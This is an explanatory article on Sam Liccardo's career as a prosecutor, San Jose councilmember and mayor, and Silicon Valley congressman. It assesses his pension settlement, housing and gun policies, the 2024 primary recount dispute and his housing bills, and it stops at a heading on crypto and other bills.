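# Sam Liccardo: from San Jose prosecutor and mayor to Silicon Valley congressman

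## Who is Sam Liccardo, and what did he do before he became mayor?

Sam Liccardo is an American lawyer and Democratic congressman for California's 16th district, which includes parts of San Jose and several smaller Silicon Valley cities. He took office in January 2025 and won a second term on November 3, 2026, with 77% of the vote, according to *Liccardo Sees Opportunities for Bipartisanship, Hacking Risks to Financial System* (Pulcrano, 2026). He sits on the House Financial Services Committee, which oversees banking, securities, insurance and housing, and on its subcommittee for digital assets, financial technology and artificial intelligence. Before Congress, he was a prosecutor for roughly seven years, a San Jose city council member for eight, and mayor of San Jose, the largest city in the Bay Area, for eight.

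### Education and work as a prosecutor

Liccardo comes from Saratoga, a wealthy suburb of San Jose, and went to Bellarmine College Preparatory, a Catholic boys' school whose graduates include many of the area's judges and politicians. He earned a bachelor's degree from Georgetown University in 1991 and degrees in law and public policy from Harvard in 1996. These dates come from his official congressional biography, reproduced in *LICCARDO, Sam T. (1970-)* on Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

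According to the same biography, he prosecuted federal crimes as an assistant United States attorney in San Diego from 1998 to 2000, then state crimes as a deputy district attorney in Santa Clara County, which includes San Jose, from 2001 to 2006. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles candidates' biographies, gives the same years and places him in the San Diego office's Border Crimes Division. *Liccardo a Favorite for Mayor in 2014*, a March 2012 profile in San Jose Inside, reports that he was the youngest prosecutor on the San Diego staff and left because he thought the war on drugs was ineffective. That reason is consistent with the job, since federal prosecutors on the Mexican border handle many smuggling cases.

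Liccardo prosecuted felony sexual assault and child exploitation in Santa Clara County. This description comes from his own campaign biography, *Meet Sam*, and the San Jose Inside profile matches it. The dates and type of work are therefore well supported, but neither account mentions a trial, a verdict or the number of cases, so readers can't judge his skill or success in the courtroom from them.

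Liccardo was still a deputy district attorney when he first ran for office, and his proposals reflected that. In April 2006, *'Mom, I Ran Away to Join the City Council Race!'* (Singh, 2006) described a downtown where cruising drivers, fights and prostitution filled Santa Clara Street on weekend nights. Liccardo proposed enforcing the 11:30 curfew for minors. He acknowledged that this might raise questions about how officers used the power, and said the city should track the demographics of the people they stopped, but that "we should not be handcuffing the police."

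### Eight years on the city council

Liccardo ran for the District 3 seat, which represents downtown. Singh noted that the seat's last four holders had all run for mayor and two had won. Liccardo came first among eight candidates in the June primary with about 43% of the vote, then faced Manny Diaz, a former state assemblyman endorsed by labor, in November.

The split between business and unions that would define his mayoral race was already visible in his 2006 run for City Council. Metro Silicon Valley's *Sam Liccardo For District 3 City Council* (2006), an endorsement by the local alternative weekly, blamed labor-sponsored measures such as the "living wage" for slowing downtown development and presented Liccardo as a talented outsider. It also listed representatives of 23 neighborhood groups among his supporters. He won the runoff by 7,883 votes to 4,977, or 61.3%, according to *2006 San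 Jose City Council election*. In 2010 he took 80.16% in the June primary and needed no runoff, but that result is a weaker sign of popularity than it looks, since San Jose Inside described his challenger as a pushover and 2006 as Liccardo's "only true election."

The city council Liccardo joined in January 2007 matters more than councils do in cities such as New York or Chicago, because San Jose has council-manager government. The council appoints a professional city manager, who runs the city's departments and hires their heads, including the police chief. Ten of the council's eleven members are elected from districts, and the eleventh, the mayor, is elected citywide. The mayor nominates the manager, sets out budget priorities each year and gets the most public attention, but cannot veto the council's decisions and has only one vote, so needs five colleagues to pass anything by majority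 vote. KQED's *Cindy Chavez and Matt Mahan Headed to Runoff in San Jose* calls this a "weak-mayor system." Liccardo can therefore take only limited credit and blame for the years when he was mayor, but he has a real share of both for his earlier years on the council, when his vote counted as much as the mayor's.

Much of his council work concerned downtown and transport. He pushed for high-rise housing, including a 23-story tower at One South Market, and was an early supporter of the campaigns to extend BART, the regional rail system, to San Jose. From 2007 he sat on the board of the county transit authority. San Jose Inside was less favorable about his part in regulating medical marijuana. He joined the majority in capping the number of collectives at ten and said he did not know how best to handle the matter, which was odd given that he had left a prosecutor's job over drug policy. The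 same profile judged his ethical conduct consistent, apart from one lapse in which he accepted tickets to a San Jose Sharks hockey game, against city rules.

### The inclusionary housing ordinance

His most lasting work as a councilmember was on housing. From 2008 he championed an inclusionary housing ordinance, which the council enacted in 2010 for projects of 20 units or more. It required developers of market-rate housing to make 15% of their units affordable, with restrictions on what those units could cost, or pay fees that the city would use to finance affordable housing elsewhere.

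The ordinance appeals to a city short of money because it provides affordable homes without raising a tax. If the developer builds them on site, people on lower incomes also live in the same developments as everyone else. But the cost falls on some mixture of the landowner, the developer and the buyers of the other 85% of units, and where margins are thin it may stop a project. California's homebuilders opposed the ordinance for that reason, and their trade association sued.

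The outcome of *California Building Industry Association v. City of San Jose* depended on whether the rule was an exaction, meaning something a government demands in return for a permit, or a land-use regulation. The builders called it an exaction and argued that the city could therefore require homes or fees only to offset harm caused by the new development, and that San Jose had not shown that building market-rate housing worsened the shortage of affordable housing. The city argued that it was regulating land use, as it does through zoning and height limits, and that such a rule need only be reasonably related to the public welfare.

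The trial court agreed with the builders and blocked the ordinance. An appeals court reversed the decision, and in June 2015 the California Supreme Court sided with the city. Its reasoning also applied to many other California cities with similar rules. But the victory came seven years after Liccardo took up the idea and five months after he became mayor, so the ordinance produced no housing while he was on the council.

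### The pension dispute

By then the cost of retirement benefits dominated city politics. In the decade before 2014, San Jose's yearly contributions to its employees' pensions and retiree health care nearly quadrupled. The city had raised benefits for years employees had already worked, and its investments had then done badly. Public pensions pay a fixed benefit, so when the fund falls short the employer has to make up the difference. San Jose did so by cutting its other spending, which eliminated more than a thousand jobs.

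San Jose cut pay for all city workers in the summer of 2011, and its police department laid off dozens of officers for the first time in its history, according to *Sam Liccardo*, a 2012 Metro Silicon Valley article on the likely candidates for mayor. Libraries closed on more days. Community centers and a police substation, which the city had built with more than $100 million of bond money, stood unopened. Metro expected the cost of supporting the city's retirees to reach $300 million to $400 million by fiscal year 2015–16, but cautioned that the number depended on which interest group calculated it. In his campaign, Liccardo preferred to cite a $3 billion "unfunded liability," the total gap between the benefits a city has promised and the money it has set aside for them.

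Chuck Reed, the mayor since 2007 and also a Democrat, made pensions the main issue of his second term, and Liccardo was one of his firmest allies. When police and firefighters agreed to a 10% pay cut in the spring of 2011, Liccardo voted against the deal because he thought the concessions were too small. He also joined four council colleagues in backing Reed's declaration of a fiscal emergency. San Jose Inside reported that these positions enraged officers and firefighters.

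In June 2012 Reed took the matter to the voters with Measure B, a city charter amendment that required steep new pension contributions from employees, among many other provisions. It passed with 69% of the vote. Unions and retired workers sued. In December 2013 a county judge struck down key parts of it, including the power to charge current employees more and to suspend retirees' cost-of-living increases, according to Willon and Johnson in *What to Listen For in Monday Night's San Jose Mayoral Debate*. Those powers were much of the point of the measure, because a city saves little in the short run by cutting only future employees' pensions.

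### The 2014 election for mayor

Term limits barred Reed from running again in 2014. Four sitting councilmembers entered the race, all of whom had supported his pension program: Liccardo, Vice Mayor Madison Nguyen, Pierluigi Oliverio and Rose Herrera. Their main opponent was Dave Cortese, a county supervisor and former councilmember. On paper Cortese and Liccardo were hard to tell apart. Both were lawyers from established local families, both had gone to Bellarmine, and both were socially progressive Democrats. (City elections in California are officially nonpartisan.)

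Liccardo and Cortese disagreed about Measure B. Liccardo supported an appeal of the judge's ruling and said that anyone who wanted to overturn the measure had to find another way to pay the retirement bill. Cortese wanted to settle the lawsuits and negotiate savings with the unions. "This war you've been hearing about needs to end," he said at a debate that KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, covered in May 2014.

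Most voters heard the dispute as an argument about crime. KQED reported that the police force had shrunk by more than a third, to about 900 officers, and that many had moved to neighboring cities to escape the effects of Measure B. Cortese said the measure had driven officers away and that their departure had led to a rise in violent crime. He promised to fill 140 vacant police positions. Liccardo replied that officers had left because of rising pension costs, that few had left since the measure passed, and that violent crime was already falling. He proposed to make a smaller force more effective with data analysis, wearable cameras and a network linking businesses' surveillance cameras.

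Each was partly right. The layoffs and pay cuts of 2011 came before Measure B, so the measure cannot explain the whole decline, and Liccardo was right that the budget had also done damage. But his account explains the 140 vacancies less well. A budget shortage explains why a city abolishes jobs, but San Jose had these jobs and could not fill them, while officers were leaving for places with better pay and benefits. The pay cut had already made San Jose a worse employer than its neighbors, and Measure B gave officers reason to expect it to get worse.

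Money and endorsements split the same way. Cortese had the support of the city's unions, the county Democratic Party and the South Bay Labor Council, whose organizers planned to call more than 100,000 likely voters. An independent fund paid for phone banks and mailers on his behalf. Its contributors included labor groups, two local cardrooms that gave $25,000 each, and Representative Anna Eshoo, whose seat in Congress Liccardo won ten years later. Liccardo had the support of Reed, the Chamber of Commerce, two former mayors and the editorial board of the *San Jose Mercury News*, which cited a book he had written about the city's problems. Carl Guardino, who ran the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, raised money for him from technology executives and lawyers in amounts of up to $25,000. Guardino told KQED he did so because of Liccardo's early work on BART and to keep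 him from being outspent.

Cortese led the June primary with 33.7%, followed by Liccardo with 25.8% and Nguyen with 20.3%. Liccardo declined the city's voluntary spending limit for the runoff. In San Jose Inside's *Liccardo Forgoes Spending Limit in San Jose Mayors Race Runoff*, his campaign manager explained that the labor council and the county party could spend unlimited amounts contacting their own members on Cortese's behalf. Two October polls showed Liccardo still trailing by six and eight points, with many voters undecided.

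He won on November 4 by 2,750 votes, 91,840 to 89,090 (50.8% to 49.2%), but it took a week of counting to determine the winner. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, later attributed his win to voters in West San Jose, the more affluent side of the city, and said Cortese's support had come from East San Jose.

The result was weak evidence of renewed support for Measure B. The measure had won 69% in 2012, and the four councilmembers who supported Reed's program had together taken 62% in the June primary, yet Liccardo barely passed half in November. The electorate was larger by then and voters were also weighing other issues, including housing costs, but many supporters of pension reform evidently did not vote for him. When he took office on January 1, 2015, he had already angered the police union, and the pension measure was still in court. Within the year he was negotiating the kind of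 settlement that Cortese had campaigned for.

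## What did he do as mayor of San Jose, and how well did it work?

### The pension settlement

Settlement talks with the unions began in April 2015. Police and firefighters reached an agreement with the city in July, eight of the nine civilian unions followed in December, and the last, which represented building inspectors, joined later. "We needed to find a Goldilocks solution," Liccardo told KQED, meaning benefits that would let the city compete for staff and that it could afford over the long term.

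Under Measure B, new hires had received much smaller pensions than colleagues hired earlier, and the settlement raised those pensions somewhat. For police and firefighters, the city's cost for each year of service went from 11.2% of pay to an estimated 14.7%, compared with 31.6% for staff on the older terms. Former employees who came back could regain those older terms, and police officers got an 8% raise. In exchange, the unions let San Jose close its retiree health plan to new employees, who would save for their own medical costs with no city contribution.

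Liccardo said the deals secured "nearly $3 billion in long-term savings," according to San Jose Inside's *San Jose Reaches Deal with 8 Unions on Measure B Settlement*. The figure comes from two memos to the council by Schembri and Maguire, both titled *Approval of the Terms of the Alternative Pension Reform Settlement Framework Agreement*. The first (2015) estimated the savings on police and firefighters over about 30 years, and the second did the same for civilian staff.

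| Source of the saving | Police and fire | Civilian staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller pensions for new hires, compared with the older terms | $1.15 billion | $941 million | $2.09 billion |
| Cheaper retiree health care | $244 million | $250 million | $494 million |
| No more supplemental payments to retirees from a special reserve | $270 million | $120 million | $390 million |

The $3 billion figure is calculated correctly, but most of the savings did not come from the settlement. San Jose had already stopped offering the older pensions to new hires and had abolished the special reserve under a part of Measure B that survived in court. Only the health care savings, about a sixth of the total, were new. The settlement's pension terms cost the city more than the rules they replaced.

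That was the critics' main point when the deal went to voters as Measure F in November 2016. Pierluigi Oliverio, who had run against Liccardo for mayor, cast the only vote against putting it on the ballot, according to the City of San José's *Resolution No. 77897* (2016). He and the Silicon Valley Taxpayers Association called the measure a "full repeal" of pension reform and said the larger pensions would cost the city $369 million more. If that figure covers a similar period, the health care savings exceed it by only about $125 million. But "full repeal" was wrong, since new officers' pensions would still cost the city less than half as much as pensions on the older terms.

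Liccardo's better argument was that the 2012 pension rules were saving money on officers, but the city could not hire the officers it needed. By then the department had lost more than 600 officers, according to KQED's *Reforming Pension Reform* (2016). Reed backed the compromise because it protected the remaining savings from further lawsuits, and Cortese also supported it. Measure F passed with 61.14% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *San Jose, California, Pension Modification Agreement, Measure F (November 2016)*.

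The police force then partly recovered. Liccardo's campaign biography credits him with adding more than 200 officers. Added to the roughly 900 officers on the force in 2014, they would bring the total to about 1,100, still well below the 1,350 or more before the cuts.

The settlement did much less about the debt for pensions employees had already earned. After Measure F, retirement payments still took more than 20% of the city's $1.4 billion general fund, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose pensions*, and the unfunded liability was almost $3 billion. The City of San José Federated City Employees' Retirement System's *June 30, 2025 Actuarial Valuation Report* projects that the city's yearly payments for the civilian plan alone will rise from $244 million in fiscal 2027 to about $272 million in 2037 before falling.

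The campaign also says Liccardo left a $30 million budget surplus, but cites no budget document. A surplus is plausible, since the city's budget director reported in 2022 that retirement costs had started to decline and projected five years of balanced budgets. It would be small, around 2% of a general fund of that size. The city's *March Budget Message for Fiscal Year 2026-2027* (2026) then forecast a $56 million shortfall, which it attributed to slowing revenue growth and rising costs. Matt Mahan had been mayor for three years by then, so the shortfall is weak evidence about Liccardo's last budget. But the city still has little room in its budget, because it cannot cut its pension debt payments.

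With the pension fight over, no major challenger ran against Liccardo in June 2018. He won re-election with 75.8% of the vote to runner-up Steve Brown's 14.3%. The result shows that his former opponents had stopped trying to remove him, but it is weak evidence of how voters rated his record because they had no serious alternative.

### Housing and homelessness

In late 2017 Liccardo called for 25,000 new homes in San Jose, 10,000 of them affordable. California cities build few homes themselves, but they can make private building cheaper and easier, and they can raise money to subsidize homes the market won't provide. Liccardo tried both. He pushed to cut fees on downtown high-rises and backyard cottages, and to allow denser building near transit.

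Raising money was harder. In 2018 he led the campaign for Measure V, a $450 million housing bond. It won 64% of the vote but failed because California requires two-thirds for such bonds. He followed it with Measure E, a tax on the sale of properties worth $2 million or more, which passed in March 2020 with 53%. That was enough because Measure E was a general tax, which also means the council may legally spend the money on anything. Supporters expected it to raise up to $70 million a year for affordable housing and homelessness. At that rate it would take more than six years to raise what Measure V would have provided, and revenue drops when fewer expensive properties sell.

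For people already homeless, Liccardo favored prefabricated units, tiny homes and converted motels, which the city could open quickly. Ordinary apartments cost so much to build in San Jose that a program relying on them would have reached few of the city's roughly 6,000 homeless residents. But much of the quicker housing is temporary, so people still need somewhere to go afterward. The clearest success in this part of his record is a campaign for homeless veterans that he started with Cortese in 2015. It avoided the problem of temporary housing by persuading landlords to accept veterans as tenants, and had housed 1,940 of them by 2020.

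His campaign now says he left San Jose with 11% fewer homeless people living on the street, but it gives no source or starting year. On the same page, it says San Jose was one of the few California cities to reduce street homelessness "in 2022," so the figure probably describes only one of his eight years as mayor. The figure also leaves out people in shelters. Moving someone from a tent to a tiny home is useful and lowers the street count, but the person may still be homeless. The claim therefore doesn't show that overall homelessness fell while he was mayor.

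Liccardo was more candid while in office. He publicly acknowledged that housing costs and homelessness were still crises, that he had made insufficient progress, and that the city was very unlikely to reach his 2017 goals. The pandemic, construction costs and the defeat of Measure V contributed to the shortfall. He had little control over the pandemic or construction costs, but construction was already expensive when he set the goals.

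### Technology companies and the Google project

Liccardo courted technology companies but refused to subsidize them. When Amazon invited cities to compete for its second headquarters in 2017, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that San Jose would offer no subsidies or tax breaks, and urged other mayors to do the same. He argued that companies choose a location for its workers and infrastructure, so a city that offers incentives is usually paying for something it would have gotten anyway.

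San Jose's experience fits that argument. Amazon, Microsoft, Micron and others announced expansions there before the pandemic. But San Jose is in Silicon Valley and already had the workers. Its experience doesn't show that subsidies are useless in cities without those workers, though subsidies might still be a bad bargain there.

The largest project was Google's plan for a campus around the main train station. Liccardo had encouraged the company for years to consider downtown, and he met its executives in late 2016 to discuss the campus. The plan grew to more than six million square feet of offices and shops, along with thousands of apartments. Before the public announcement in June 2017, Liccardo signed a nondisclosure agreement while Google bought dozens of private parcels.

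Housing and labor activists objected to the secrecy and to the likely effect on rents. Liccardo replied that talks over the sale of public land began only after the announcement, and that dozens of public meetings followed. The agreement was meant to stop landowners from raising their prices once they knew who was buying. That is a normal commercial concern, but it was mainly Google's, since the company was paying for the private land. Residents benefited from the secrecy only if the project would have failed without it, and they couldn't debate the project while the secrecy lasted. Liccardo also apologized for leaving a downtown condominium owned by his wife off his financial disclosures until 2018. The city attorney found that the condominium was too far from the site to create a legal conflict of interest.

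The terms were good for the city on paper. Google agreed to buy the public land at an elevated price, restrict rents on a quarter of the homes, and provide public benefits worth more than $1 billion. The council approved the project unanimously in May 2021. The approval did not require Google to build, and the company paused the project in 2023, after Liccardo had left office. Because the rent-restricted apartments depend on construction, the $1 billion is a better measure of how well he negotiated than of what residents received.

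His work on internet access produced results sooner. In 2019 he launched a $24 million Digital Inclusion Fund to provide broadband, devices and training to low-income families. After schools closed in the pandemic, the city gave mobile hotspots to 15,800 children by October 2020 and extended free Wi-Fi through a partnership with the East Side Union High School District. Liccardo planned to connect 300,000 East San Jose residents by 2022. His campaign now claims "more than 200,000," which is fewer than planned but still a large number. The figure seems to include everyone who lives where the service is available, and fewer people will have used it.

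### The gun ordinance

Liccardo first proposed requiring gun owners to carry liability insurance and pay a yearly fee in 2019. The council passed the ordinance in early 2022, after a mass shooting at a San Jose rail yard in May 2021. No other American city had such a law.

The insurance must cover accidental shootings, and a homeowner's or renter's policy can satisfy the requirement. Owners fill out a form and keep it with the gun. According to KQED's *San Jose has big ambitions for gun control*, the insurance is meant to give owners a reason to take safety classes and store their guns securely, much as car insurers reward careful drivers. Under the *San Jose, CA Code of Ordinances*, a person whose gun is lost or stolen remains its legal owner for insurance purposes until they report it, which encourages prompt reports.

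The fee, provisionally $25 per household, would go to a nonprofit chosen by the city manager to spend on services for gun owners, their families and people close to them, such as suicide prevention and domestic violence programs. Targeting this group is sensible because people who live with a gun face more risk from it than strangers do. But even if all of the city's estimated 52,000 gun-owning households paid, the fee would raise only $1.3 million a year. A researcher working with the city estimated that gun violence cost San Jose taxpayers $442 million between 2013 and 2019, or about $63 million a year.

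Councilmember Dev Davis, in *Why the Gun Harm Reduction Ordinance Will Not Work*, objected that the law burdened lawful owners and left the nonprofit's spending without oversight. Davis cast the only vote against the insurance requirement. Mahan, then a councilmember, also opposed the fee.

The National Association for Gun Rights and a coalition led by the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association sued the city. In July 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the Second Amendment claims in *National Association for Gun Rights, Inc. v. City of San Jose*. Under the Supreme Court's 2022 *Bruen* decision, a court first asks whether the amendment's text covers what the plaintiffs want to do. If it does, the government must show that its rule fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation.

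Judge Beth Labson Freeman found that the Second Amendment's text does not cover keeping a gun without insuring against accidents. The city can fine an uninsured owner but cannot take the gun. Freeman also found a historical parallel in 19th-century surety laws, which made some people post a bond before carrying weapons in public. The gun-rights group argued that those laws applied only to people reasonably accused of being dangerous, while San Jose's applies to every gun owner. Freeman called the distinction fair but not decisive, because insurers would charge low-risk owners little. She also found that the $25 fee was not "exorbitant," and the law exempts people in financial hardship.

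The argument that most gun owners already have household insurance that complies helped the ordinance in court, but it also weakens the case for the ordinance as policy. If they do, the requirement costs them nothing and gives them no new reason to be careful. Insurance for accidents also does little about suicides and homicides, which account for most gun deaths.

Liccardo called the ruling "a victory for San Jose today" in a statement the San Jose Mercury News carried. The ruling left open a serious question: whether, as the plaintiffs argued, the fee would violate the First Amendment by forcing them to fund a private group's message. Freeman held that it was too early to decide because the city had not chosen the group, and said the plaintiffs would quite likely be able to bring the claim once it had.

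In September 2024, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held in *Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association v. City of San Jose* (2024) that the taxpayer groups had no standing to sue because they faced no real threat of having to pay. It also vacated Freeman's ruling on whether the fee is a tax that needed voters' approval. Some accounts say the appeals court upheld the ordinance, but it did not decide that question. A trial court has ruled in favor of the insurance requirement, while two of the main challenges to the fee remain undecided.

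The groups lacked standing because the city had barely begun to carry out its law. The insurance rule took effect on January 1, 2023, and two months later the city had fined no one and collected no money, according to San Jose Inside's *San José Reports No Citations under New Gun Law* (2023). When the city first asked nonprofits whether they were interested in running the program, none replied. In the 2024 appeal, both sides agreed that the ordinance had no history of enforcement, and the court could not tell whether the city had come any closer to choosing a nonprofit. Owners don't have to send their insurance forms to anyone, so the city can't easily tell how many comply. Liccardo had left office when the insurance rule took effect, and his successor had voted against the fee, but the city struggled to find a nonprofit because of the design Liccardo had championed.

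### The public records case

In 2022 the news site San José Spotlight and the First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, sued Liccardo and the city under the California Public Records Act. They alleged that he had conducted city business from his personal email and, when people requested such messages, had denied having them and refused to look for them.

The California Supreme Court had already ruled in 2017, in a case against San Jose itself, that messages about public business are public records even when an official keeps them in a private account. Otherwise, any official could avoid the public records law by switching accounts.

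On August 29, 2023, a Santa Clara County judge ruled that Liccardo and the city had failed in their legal duty to locate public records, and criticized the use of personal accounts for official business. The city had to pay $500,000 toward the plaintiffs' legal fees. Unlike this ruling, the complaint about the Google nondisclosure agreement concerned his judgment, and reasonable people could take his side.

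## How did he win a seat in Congress, and what has he done there?

### Teaching after city hall

Term limits ended Liccardo's time as mayor, and in April 2023 he began teaching part-time at Stanford Law School. His first course, "How Cities Can Save the World," ran through June for 25 graduate students and covered homelessness, violent crime and global warming. He admitted to San José Spotlight that the title was "aspirational." He almost certainly taught a second course that autumn, *Confronting Our Housing and Homelessness Crises*. The law school's catalog describes its teacher only as the former mayor of one of the country's dozen largest cities, but The Stanford Daily's *‘A critical need’* (2024) reported that Liccardo's courses there dealt with urban issues and housing policy.

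Sam Liccardo's campaign biography lists San José State University among the places where he has taught "in recent years." That is a stretch if it refers to the local government class he taught there in spring 2011, while he was on the city council (Wara, 2011, *San Jose city council member to teach local civics at SJSU*).

Liccardo was already considering Congress when he started at Stanford, and had paid for a poll to test his chances. In November 2023, Anna Eshoo announced that she would retire after three decades in the House. Liccardo, who had volunteered for her winning campaign in 1992, entered the race for her seat in December. He told The Stanford Daily that, as mayor, he had kept meeting members of Congress who treated homelessness and housing costs as local problems, and that his year of teaching had persuaded him they were national.

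### The primary and the recount

In California's top-two congressional primaries, all candidates appear on one ballot, and the two with the most votes advance to the general election, whatever their party. Joe Biden had won 75.4% of the district's vote in 2020, so two Democrats could easily face each other in November. Nine Democrats and two Republicans ran, so a candidate could advance with a small share of the vote.

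Liccardo came first on March 5, 2024, with 38,489 votes, or 21.1%. Evan Low, a state assemblyman, and Joe Simitian, a county supervisor whom Eshoo had endorsed, tied for second with 30,249 votes each. Under state law both would advance, making November a three-way race.

Neither Low nor Simitian had a reason to request a recount, since it could only eliminate one of them, but Liccardo stood to gain from a recount. A poll for his campaign, completed on April 8, showed him ten points ahead of Low in a two-way race but only five points ahead with Simitian included. The next day, election officials confirmed that two voters had requested a recount. One later withdrew. The other was Jonathan Padilla, finance director of Liccardo's 2014 mayoral campaign, who had also donated $1,000 to his congressional campaign. Padilla said he was making the request on behalf of Low, whose campaign called that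 "disingenuous."

The recount gave Low 12 more votes and Simitian seven. Low finished ahead by 30,261 to 30,256, and Simitian was out.

KNTV, a local television station, reported that a new super PAC called Count the Vote was paying for the recount, with checks signed by a lawyer who had represented Liccardo. On April 19, Max Zarzana, who led an association of county government attorneys, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission. He alleged that Liccardo's campaign had secretly coordinated with the super PAC, which the law forbids. The campaign denied being behind the recount but defended the idea, saying "every vote should be counted."

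A month later Neighbors for Results, a super PAC supporting Liccardo, disclosed that it had paid Count the Vote $102,000. Neighbors for Results got nearly all of its money from Michael Bloomberg, whose 2020 presidential campaign Liccardo had co-chaired in California. The two super PACs shared a treasurer, a lawyer who represented Padilla in the recount request. A second attorney then filed a complaint alleging that the groups had broken campaign finance law to hide their connection to Liccardo's campaign.

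The payments show that Liccardo's supporters financed the recount, but not that he or his staff arranged it, which the coordination charge depends on. The shared lawyers and the timing of the poll make coordination plausible. However, a small number of election lawyers handle much of this work, and any supporter could see that Liccardo would benefit from a two-way race. Neither complaint is a finding that anyone broke the law.

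### The general election

Low had the support of Governor Gavin Newsom and the state Democratic Party, according to The Hill's *Former San José mayor wins California House seat, dealing blow to Newsom* (2024). The South Bay Labor Council, which had worked to defeat Liccardo in 2014, also backed Low. Liccardo had some labor support this time. *Liccardo Declared the Winner in CA-16* (2024), a campaign release published by El Observador, lists the Northern California carpenters' union and the Laborers' International Union among his supporters, along with several environmental groups and the four daily newspapers that endorsed in the race.

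Low faced a campaign finance complaint of his own in October. Defend the Vote, a group that had endorsed Liccardo, alleged that Low had spent nearly $600,000 from his state campaign account on advertisements that reached voters in the congressional district. State campaigns can accept larger individual donations than federal ones and can take money directly from corporations.

Liccardo won by 179,583 votes to 128,893, or 58.2% to 41.8%. His large margin and his earlier lead in the three-way poll suggest that the recount did not decide who took the seat. But Simitian's supporters lost the chance to vote for him in November, and the contest might have been closer if Simitian had been in it.

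### His committee seat

House Democrats put Liccardo on the Financial Services Committee on January 7, 2025, four days after he took office. The party calls this committee and three others, Appropriations, Energy and Commerce, and Ways and Means, "exclusive," meaning their members normally serve on no other committee. Seats on the four are in demand because these committees control so much money and regulation, and they usually go to longer-serving members. Liccardo was one of two first-term Democrats to get one, according to a release from his office, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Appointed to House Committee on Financial Services* (2025).

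He wanted the committee mainly for its authority over housing, he told Rusch (2025), in *San Mateo County representatives to serve on Financial Services*. Yet he did not get a seat on its housing subcommittee. The House Financial Services Committee's *Electing Minority Members to the subcommittees of the Committee on Financial Services* (2025) lists him on three others:

- Digital Assets, Financial Technology and Artificial Intelligence
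- National Security, Illicit Finance, and International Financial Institutions
- Oversight and Investigations

He can still vote on housing bills when they go before the full committee, and he found a partner in Mike Flood, the Nebraska Republican who chairs the housing subcommittee.

### The housing bills

Republicans controlled the House, so none of Liccardo's bills could pass without their support. He told the San Mateo Daily Journal in mid-2025 that he would not get Republican votes for more rental vouchers, but that both parties wanted more homes. He therefore focused his bills on the rules and financing that slow construction. He told San José Spotlight that none of the bills would solve the housing crisis alone.

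Four bills he sponsored or supported became part of the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, a package of more than 50 housing and banking provisions.

| Bill | What it does | House sponsor | Liccardo's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUILD Housing Act | Simplifies environmental review for some federally funded housing | Liccardo | Sponsor |
| RESIDE Act | Creates pilot grants for turning vacant commercial and industrial buildings into affordable housing | Liccardo | Sponsor |
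| Unlocking Housing Supply Through Streamlined and Modernized Reviews Act | Excludes small projects, renovations and infill from some environmental reviews | Mike Flood, Republican | Co-lead |
| Property Improvement and Manufactured Housing Loan Modernization Act | Raises limits on federally insured loans for manufactured homes and backyard cottages | Jim Himes, Democrat | Original cosponsor |

The two review bills change how the National Environmental Policy Act applies to housing. That law requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of projects they fund, so a small apartment building may need a federal review because the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) paid for part of it. Reviews can catch problems such as contaminated soil, but they add time and cost. The case for skipping them is strongest for renovations and for infill, which means building on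 vacant lots in already developed areas.

The RESIDE Act may do little at first. Its pilot program receives money only in years when Congress gives HOME, the main federal grant program for affordable housing, more than $1.35 billion, according to House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026). The loan bill is more likely to have an effect because it raises the limits by an average of 107%, according to Jim Himes's office (2026).

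### How the package became law

In February 2026, the House voted 390 to 9 for a first version that included the two environmental review bills. The Senate passed its own version in March, which included the loan bill. In May, the House voted 396 to 13 for a package that also contained the RESIDE Act, according to *House Passes Bill Co-Lead by Olszewski to Close Attainable Housing Shortage* (2026), from Johnny Olszewski's office. Congress finished work on the legislation in June.

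President Trump had praised the package that month as historic, and his advisers had negotiated parts of it. Then he canceled the signing ceremony and called the bill "a big yawn," according to NPR's *Largest housing affordability bill in decades becomes law without Trump's signature* (2026). He said he would not sign it because the Senate had failed to pass the SAVE America Act, a voter-identification bill.

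Liccardo's office responded with a release headed *President Trump Blocks Liccardo's Bipartisan Housing Bills*, but the package became law without Trump's signature on July 11, 2026. While Congress is in session, a bill becomes law if the president neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays. Trump never vetoed the package, and the House had passed it with far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. No bill had become law without a president's signature since 2016, according to O'Donnell (2026), in *Trump undercuts GOP midterms message with snub of housing bill*.

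### How much of it was his?

The June release also said that Liccardo had "authored" all four bills. In July, his office's *Despite Trump, Landmark Housing Bill Becomes Law* more cautiously described them as bills he "led or co-led." Official records support that description for three of them. He sponsored the BUILD and RESIDE Acts, and the committee's Democrats credit him with co-leading Flood's bill. They credit only Himes for the loan bill, though Liccardo was one of three members who joined Himes in introducing it, according to U.S. Congress' *Property Improvement and Manufactured Housing Loan Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

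It is uncertain whether Liccardo even authored the two bills he sponsored. Senators introduced an identical BUILD Housing Act six days before he did (U.S. Congress, 2025), and Senators Jim Banks and Mark Warner introduced their own RESIDE Act two months before his version. Members of the two chambers often work on such bills together, so who wrote the text can't be determined from the dates, but neither idea was clearly his alone.

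His office also said that his four bills were the most of any first-term Democrat. That claim depends on counting the loan bill. Without it he has three, and the committee's Democrats credit Janelle Bynum of Oregon, also in her first term, with at least three.

Still, two bills that he sponsored and a third that he co-led are a good result for a new member of the minority party. Some of his other aims became law through colleagues' bills. For example, he had introduced the Unlock Act to help cities spend federal community development grants on building affordable housing, and the package allows this through a bill by Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat.

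When the San Mateo Daily Journal asked Liccardo whether the law would make it easier for anyone to buy a home within 12 months, he said the answer was "almost certainly no." He estimated that 90% of the action in housing lies with state and local governments, which is consistent with his experience as mayor, when he missed his own housing goals. He wants to follow the RESIDE pilot with a tax credit for converting buildings. The credit could reach many more projects, but he is not on the Ways and Means Committee, which would have to approve it.

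Liccardo did not write the law's most disputed provision, which stops investors who own more than 350 single-family homes from buying more. He supported limits on such purchases but opposed major restrictions on companies that build new houses to rent, and he welcomed a compromise that removed some of those restrictions. The distinction makes sense if the problem is a housing shortage, because companies that build houses add to the supply, unlike investors who buy existing ones.

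### Crypto, troops and other bills

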